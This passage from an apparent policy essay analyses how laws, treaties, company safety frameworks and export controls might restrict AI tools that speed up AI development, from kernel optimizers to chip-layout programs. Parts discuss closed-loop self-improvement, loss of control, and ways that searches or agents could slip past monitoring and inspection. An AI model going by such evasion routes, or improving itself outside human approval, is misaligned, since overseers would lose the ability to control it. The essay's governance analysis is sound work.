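Later evidence favors Ngo and Shah's view of which tools work best. Developers now use general language models to work on kernels, training code and chip design, tasks they could once have given only to specialized programs. But Drexler was right that improvement doesn't have to happen inside one self-modifying system. At Google and Anthropic, it comes from many tools, agents and people working on separate parts of the job.

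Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* keeps the main claim that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool", arguing that coordinating tools is just another task. Its best example of what a narrow tool can do is automatic differentiation. Researchers used to work out by hand how the error of each new type of network depended on its weights. Programs such as Theano automated this, which opened deep learning to many more people. However, Theano contained no AI, so a ban on general systems would not have applied to it.

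The essay also grants that language models now supply a "more integrated kind of generality". They interpret requests, propose solutions, review results and operate other tools, which is most of the coordinating work. Nobody has yet shown a collection of narrow services running a research program without people or a general model coordinating it, though this may be possible.

If someone built such a collection, regulators would have to decide whether it was one system or many. Aguirre's tiers don't settle this. Shah points out that Drexler's services would be generally intelligent as a group, so a regulator could put the whole group in RT-3 even if every member was narrow. That might work when one company runs all the services. It would be much harder if the layout program came from Cadence, the tuner from Google and the kernel writer from an open-source project, and another company combined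 their results.

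## Proposals to prohibit AI that improves AI

If the law prohibited using AI to improve AI, regulators would not have to decide whether a thousand cooperating services form one general system. In the 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler calls the automation of research and development the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, which is a reason to regulate the development process itself. A law that covers only finished systems would allow this automation to continue until it had produced a system the law prohibits.

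### A Narrow Path and "found systems"

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published the plan *A Narrow Path* in 2024. In the first phase, governments would pass laws strict enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One condition of this phase is that no AI improves other AIs. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it would take more political will than his own plan, because it relies on flat prohibitions and puts all frontier development under a single international body.

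ControlAI does not oppose narrow AI. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, discussed the benefits of narrow AI and the case against self-improving AI in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024). But some narrow systems improve AI, so a ban on AI that improves AI needs to specify which of them it covers.

Soon after the plan came out, a critic objected that the condition would be too unpopular to pass or, if lawmakers weakened it, too weak to be useful. The critic also thought it would add little protection beyond the plan's other conditions. ControlAI replied that the condition applies only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimization, and not to AI or other code that people wrote. Neural networks are found systems because training sets their weights. ControlAI said the condition would therefore affect a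 very small share of AI activities and leave most harmless software alone. The counterargument was that nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, is a found system, so the condition would still be a heavy burden.

The critic's side of this exchange has held up better. If a programmer asks a chatbot to fix a bug in a training script, a found system is helping to improve an AI. That was a minor use in 2024, but AI now writes most of Google's production code, and a strict version of the rule would stop much of the daily work at any leading AI company. People who want such companies to slow down may see that as a benefit, but the rule is no longer the small exception to normal practice that ControlAI had presented it as.

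ControlAI has since put more weight on superintelligence itself. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for policies on superintelligence and its "precursor technologies", and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom and "monitor and restrict" the precursors. How such a law would treat a kernel optimizer depends on what counts as a precursor. The earlier plan had already been criticized as vague. A June 2025 hackathon entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, summarized in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, began by correcting that plan's definitions.

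### MIRI's research restrictions

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research according to what it would produce, whether a person or an AI does the work. Alongside its compute thresholds, it covers four kinds of research:

- Training methods that would significantly raise the capability of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop it.
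- Methods for spreading training over many sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the thresholds.
- Advances in the manufacture of AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would classify each restricted topic as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

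Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A jump like that could come with little warning. They include chip design because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data center easier to hide. The body could also add other approaches to AI, such as fast genetic algorithms in the tradition of Koza or old-fashioned symbolic AI in the tradition of Lenat, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

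The list explicitly includes chip design, but not kernels or tuning. A kernel that makes training 1% faster falls far short of a dramatic reduction. Even a much faster kernel might fall outside the first category, since it usually leaves the number of operations unchanged. According to the commentary on the article, however, a ban would need to cover all research that might make AIs more efficient to train, which would include kernels and tuning. The treaty also restricts research that undermines verification. That could cover kernels for training on consumer hardware, because Scher and colleagues suggest that regulators might have to add, for example, research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently.

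### Aguirre's two footnotes

Aguirre's tiers classify finished systems, but two footnotes in his essay go further. In the first, he writes that it would be wise to forbid intrinsically dangerous development, such as systems that can autonomously self-improve and "self-replicating and evolving systems". He probably means systems that copy and change themselves, not systems like AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs.

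According to the second footnote, some especially risky uses should trigger more scrutiny than a system's general capability would. Its example is an expert virology system, which should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The footnote doesn't mention optimizers, but a regulator could apply the same reasoning to them.

The comparison with virology is limited because a virology system's answer could directly help somebody make a pathogen, while a faster kernel is harmless until a developer uses it to train a dangerous model. The maker of a kernel optimizer would have to write a safety case about the models later trained with its kernels. That is close to impossible for a product on general sale, but quite feasible for a company like Google, which knows what models it trains with its own kernels.

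### Four cases

The table applies the proposals to a compiler whose rules people wrote, a tuner (such as Vizier), AlphaChip, and AlphaEvolve working on a kernel for training Gemini. It follows the wording of MIRI's article, not the broader commentary.

| Case | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's draft | Aguirre's footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Legal: people wrote it | Legal to use; developing one that made training dramatically cheaper might not be | Legal |
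| Hyperparameter tuner | Probably legal: people wrote the search program | Probably legal for ordinary tuning | Legal: it doesn't improve itself |
| AlphaChip | A found system; prohibited if a better chip counts as a better AI | Restricted for AI chips, legal for others | Not self-improving, but could go in a higher tier |
| AlphaEvolve on a Gemini kernel | Prohibited if faster training counts as improvement | Probably legal, because the gain is small | Unclear: Gemini speeds up its own training, but people choose the task and approve the result |

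The test for found systems depends on where a tool came from, which has little to do with how much it speeds up AI. Simulated annealing does the same job as AlphaChip and scored better in most of the San Diego tests, but it would stay legal because people wrote it. Apple's tuning method, a hand-written random search, would also be legal, while AlphaEvolve could be illegal even though its saving on Gemini was smaller than the saving from Apple's method.

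The definition also leaves the status of an optimizer's products unclear. AlphaEvolve found the tile-size rule by automatic search, so the rule might itself be a found system, which Google could not use to train Gemini. If the rule counts as ordinary code, Google could keep using it. Lion is even harder to classify because people edited it after an automatic search found it.

MIRI's approach matches the effect more closely, but it would allow some uses of a program and prohibit others. MediaTek could use AlphaChip to lay out a phone chip, but Google could not use it to lay out a TPU. An inspector could tell the two chips apart fairly easily by looking at the circuit. However, AlphaChip learns from the chip blocks it has already laid out, so training on permitted chips might make it better at laying out prohibited ones.

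### Does the argument prove too much?

Any useful tool speeds up AI development a little, as do power stations and linear algebra courses. If contributing to general AI were enough to justify a ban, the ban would have to cover most of the economy. This objection is sound against a rule that restricts every contribution, so anyone defending the argument for a ban has to explain how AlphaEvolve differs from a tool such as a compiler or a spreadsheet.

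A law could define the restricted tools by purpose, covering only those that somebody builds or uses to improve general AI. This would exempt spreadsheets and power stations. However, it would include torch.compile, which exists to speed up neural networks, and it might miss a general-purpose tuner that a company uses on a language model. Companies can also describe the purpose of a tool however they like. It is easier to check how they use it, at least on their own models.

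A second answer is for the law to ignore small contributions and restrict large ones. But if a law restricted any tool that cut the cost of training by more than 10%, ten tools that each cut the cost by 2% would all be legal, even though together they would cut it by 18%.

The think tank IFP avoids this problem by setting thresholds for activities instead of tools. Policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to shift resources towards spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes this as part of a package of 23 policy ideas. The AI Futures Project goes further and wants to slow the whole research timeline so that superintelligence arrives no earlier than 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A limit on the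 overall pace would remove the need to sort tools, but somebody would have to measure the pace. Even with access to internal data, METR could only narrow the current speedup at Anthropic to a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

Thresholds for research are also hard to write. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, describes a "specification problem": the more precisely a threshold is defined, for example as a benchmark score, the less it matches the risk people worry about. The researchers interviewed disagreed about whether such red lines would work. One who had left a frontier company called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

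The third answer is automation. A compiler gets better only when a person improves it, and that person can stop. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* proposes a restriction on this basis. A closed-loop system corrects itself, whereas an open-loop system can't respond to its own results, so a person has to improve it and can use judgment in doing so. The essay compares a nuclear force that waits for a human decision with a "dead hand" that launches automatically.

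Taken literally, this rule is much too broad, because it would cover a hyperparameter tuner and even a thermostat, which also respond to their own results. It makes more sense to apply the rule to AI development as a whole and ask whether people still decide what to improve and whether to use the result. By that test, the tuner and AlphaChip are parts of a process that people run. AlphaEvolve is too, for now, since engineers pick the kernel and approve the new code. The rule would cover a general agent that picks its own targets, runs the experiments and trains its successor.

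Automation is the best of the three answers because it identifies the feedback that makes AI different from a power station. The rule would still need to measure the degree of automation, or a company could comply by having an engineer click "approve" on thousands of changes a day. It would mostly restrict general agents, so most narrow optimizers would stay legal.

### A few lines of code

Aguirre argues that prohibitions need crisp definitions and practical enforcement. An inspector who reads the code for a training run can see which methods it uses, but can't tell whether a person or a program found them. If a law forbade AlphaEvolve to work on Google's infrastructure, for example, its one-line scheduling rule would still be short enough for an engineer to have thought of it. It would be even harder to tell where a learning rate of 0.00032 came from.

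Aguirre suggests "attested training", in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation used to train a model. The proof would show that the declared code ran, but not whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors would not need to know whether a person or an AI devised a training method. Medium-sized runs could use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, and Scher and colleagues would treat a novel algorithm as evidence of restricted research. This should work fairly well for a new update rule or architecture, which is visible in the code, but it works less well for kernels. Better kernels that raised utilization from 40% to 44% would shorten a run of 10^23 FLOP on 100 H100s from about 29 days to 26, and nobody could infer from that difference that an AI had written them.

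Inspectors could instead look for the search itself, but many searches need few chips. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities would be enough to train AlphaChip on a new block or to meta-train Celo2. One early reader of *A Narrow Path* thought its main weakness was that monitoring large data centers does little to stop progress in algorithms. A company could also run the search in a country that had not signed the treaty and email the result back.

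Scher and colleagues therefore rely heavily on monitoring people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or in neighboring fields, and would track their employment. Auditors from both countries would work inside high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers could get asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could bind them. If there was credible evidence against a site, the treaty's executive council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours.

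How practical this is depends on how many people have the necessary skills:

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees at the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the most relevant chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

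Governments could plausibly stay in contact with the first two groups. They would probably notice a large secret project, because it would need many researchers and chips. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller effort might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware. Tuning and kernel work can be done on that scale. Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, needed one person, an agent and about two days.

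Agents also make monitoring people less effective. Any of the 18 people who helped with AlphaEvolve's scheduling project could have reported it if it had been illegal. If one engineer and a group of agents do the same work, there is only one potential whistleblower, and the agents have no employment records to check.

The draft allows companies to keep running existing models, partly because these did not obviously seem able to advance research towards superintelligence in August 2025. METR's findings at Anthropic make that hard to assume now. Scher and colleagues expected the problem to get worse with delay, because it is much harder to verify that a finished model isn't doing forbidden research than to detect the training of a new one. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons and could also scan for work on training code. But they would have trouble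 telling a kernel for a language model from one for medical images, since both may need the same matrix multiplication. They also can't scan conversations with a downloaded model that someone runs on their own computer.

Once someone has made a discovery, a government can try to keep it secret. Scher and colleagues want secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries. They cite two precedents: American law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, and the export controls that the United States applied to cryptography until 1996. The cryptography controls are the closer parallel, but they are not encouraging. In the 1990s, protesters printed a working encryption program on T-shirts, because it was only a few lines long.

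## Thresholds and export controls on AI research and chip design tools

Leading AI developers have already set thresholds for automated AI research in their own safety policies, and the United States requires licenses to export some chip design software. These rules mostly address general models or foreign rivals, so a narrow optimizer could easily fall outside all of them.

### The companies' thresholds

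A threshold can depend on what one model is able to do or on how fast AI is improving overall. No kernel tuner can replace a research team, so a test of ability will always miss it. A test of pace could register it, because faster kernels shorten development whatever produced them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all use both:

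| Company | Test of ability | Test of pace | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | High: stronger security. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
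| Anthropic | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Twice the previous rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation | Logging of AI development, alignment tests, risk reports with outside review |
| Google DeepMind | Could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Higher security, and a safety case before release or risky internal use |

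OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document about the company's legal obligations, says OpenAI will also keep using its 2025 framework. The newer document treats self-improvement as one way of losing control of a model. Its tiers describe how independently and deceptively a model can act, and none of them measures the pace of improvement.

The fivefold speedup is a very high threshold. OpenAI's example is going from its model o1 to o3 in only four weeks, which implies that this originally took about 20 weeks. METR estimates a speedup of about 2 for Anthropic, which would be well below the threshold. A single model also has to cause the speedup, so a collection of tuners that achieved it together would not count.

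In practice, OpenAI mostly tests ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five sets of tasks for self-improvement:

- finding real bugs in OpenAI's experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix
- writing kernels for the company's own hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model on one H100
- improving an existing open model with five hours of further training
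- solving 72 problems in the style of machine-learning competitions

Astra scored 78% on the bugs, below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Narrow optimizers exist for the kernel and training tasks, but a specialized program could beat Astra at both without affecting the rating. According to the card, success with a small model also doesn't show an ability to plan and run training at frontier scale.

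The halt at the Critical level may not last long. Astra reached that level in cybersecurity, where the same rule applies. OpenAI strengthened its security and monitoring, paused the work that did not yet comply, and released the model. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed a threshold. It notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the GPT-5.5 system card. The Astra card reports outside tests for biology and cybersecurity, but only OpenAI's own tests for self-improvement.

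Anthropic may already be close to its own threshold for the pace of AI progress. The company compares current progress with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In its example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is at the threshold, though the plausible range extends well above and below it.

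Narrow optimizers could contribute to 81-fold growth, but to cause it alone they would have to supply the extra factor of nine every year. That would take more than eight improvements a year as large as Apple's 1.3-fold gain, on top of the ordinary tuning already in the baseline.

AI tools could double the pace of progress without crossing the threshold. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year, but human ideas are running out, and growth would fall to threefold without the tools. If the tools keep growth at ninefold, they have doubled the pace, because one year of ninefold growth equals two years of threefold growth (3 × 3 = 9). Yet the overall rate has stayed the same. Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026 to exclude such cases, because it wants to detect progress that is likely to keep accelerating. Anthropic (2026) had already clarified in April that doubling researchers'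 productivity isn't enough to cross the threshold.

Crossing Anthropic's threshold doesn't automatically stop development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the goals in its safety roadmap, which the policy describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic does promise to delay development where necessary if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Its planned logs of all critical development work could include a narrow optimizer's runs, but most of the other measures concern general models.

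Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially" faster progress. It may use its own records of how much AI speeds up research, and its October report found no significant acceleration. The threshold applies to models, which the glossary defines as systems with significant generality. AlphaChip is therefore outside the framework, however much it speeds up chip design. AlphaEvolve contains a Gemini model, which the company would assess.

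In its framework, Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from models built into larger systems and treats this as a reason for less costly security, since a thief who stole only the weights would gain less. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest changes but criticizes the company's reliance on internal judgment. There is no agreed outside standard to replace that judgment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, experts have not agreed on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

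### Proposals to pace automated research

A company that slows down alone may fall behind, which is Anthropic's reason for not committing to all the measures it recommends for the industry. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives, asked the US government for help with this problem in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 two days later (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

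The signers of *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter presents this as an option to buy time and doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. It would be hard to tell from the letter whether a hyperparameter search counts as automated AI development. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate among themselves.

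Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed more specific rules. In a June essay, he compared AI to aircraft and called for binding technical tests like the Federal Aviation Administration's. The tests would cover automated research as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

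The wait would delay the next model by less than its full length, because work could continue with the older model. If the new model makes development s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days costs

delay = W × (1 − 1/s).

A 90-day wait sets work back 45 days if the new model would double the pace, and 72 days if it would make development five times as fast. The setback would be only eight days for a tool that speeds up the work by 10%, but a narrow optimizer would probably not count as a much stronger model. Google could keep running AlphaEvolve with an old Gemini model, but would have to wait before using a much stronger one on its training code.

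David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The suspicion has some basis, since the head of a leading developer is proposing the rules, and a large company can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer. But the wait would mainly burden companies with much stronger models, and their competitors could use the time to catch up. How far the plan favors established companies depends a lot on which developers it covers.

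### Export controls on chip design software

Export controls can already affect general models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with them. Controls on chip design software more closely resemble a rule for narrow optimizers, because they restrict a tool that people use to make other things.

In August 2022 the US Commerce Department announced a license requirement for software specially designed to develop chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel completely, while in the older FinFET type it covers only three sides. The full surround reduces leakage at very small sizes. The rule applies to software that turns a hardware description into the file a factory uses, or that optimizes power or timing. The rule followed an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement,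 a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on technology with military uses.

This definition is fairly precise, but it would probably miss AlphaChip, whose score doesn't depend on the type of transistor. Nvidia's H100 and B200 use FinFETs, so even software made specifically to design such accelerators would be outside the rule. Commercial tools can handle several kinds of transistor, and the department had to ask the industry which features were specific to gate-all-around circuits.

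In late May 2025 the department went much further and told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licenses to supply chip design software to China, whatever type of transistor the customer used. Synopsys stopped its sales and services there. The department withdrew the requirement in early July, after a trade deal in which China agreed to ease exports of rare earths. Six weeks was too short to show much about the effect on Chinese chips. But the episode shows that a government can trade such a control away, which would be a serious weakness in a control meant to prevent dangerous AI.

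These controls were practical because the three companies supply most of the market and keep some control over their software after selling it. Customers use it under licenses that expire, and they need updates when a factory changes its process. The finished design has to go to one of the few factories that can make advanced chips. Enforcement was still imperfect. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. The university bought the tools under another name, and some Cadence employees in China knew this.

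A government could control AlphaEvolve in much the same way, since Google can close a customer's account, but nobody can cut off users of the open-source OpenEvolve. American export rules also generally exempt published software, so a company could avoid a license requirement by publishing its optimizer. Unlike a chip design, an optimized kernel can be used without being manufactured.

### Nuclear equipment lists

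Nuclear exporters have controlled tools since the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material. A member may export it to a country without nuclear weapons only if international safeguards, such as inspections, apply to the material. A committee of exporting countries published a list of such equipment in 1974, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments, maintains a similar one, known as the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers the safeguards. The list includes rotor tubes for uranium-enrichment centrifuges and defines them by their dimensions and material.

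The trigger list did not cover the general industrial machines that can make rotor tubes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought a lot of ordinary industrial equipment for a secret weapons program. In 1992 the suppliers added a list of dual-use items, such as high-strength steel and flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin tubes. Governments license these case by case, considering the buyer and the intended use.

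Most narrow optimizers, like the flow-forming machine, have both harmless and risky uses. Software written to coordinate training across 100,000 accelerators might belong on a trigger list, because it has hardly any other use. A program that speeds up matrix multiplication would have to go on a dual-use list, and its supplier would need to find out what each buyer planned to train.

The nuclear lists work fairly well because they cover physical objects with measurable properties, which few companies can make, and because inspectors can visit the buyer. Designs have been much harder to contain. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch company, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a centrifuge plant also needs thousands of precisely made parts, and in 2003 the authorities stopped a ship carrying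 some to Libya. Anyone who copies an optimizer's code, by contrast, has a working tool. The authorities could intercept only the chips it runs on, and a single GPU is enough for Celo2.
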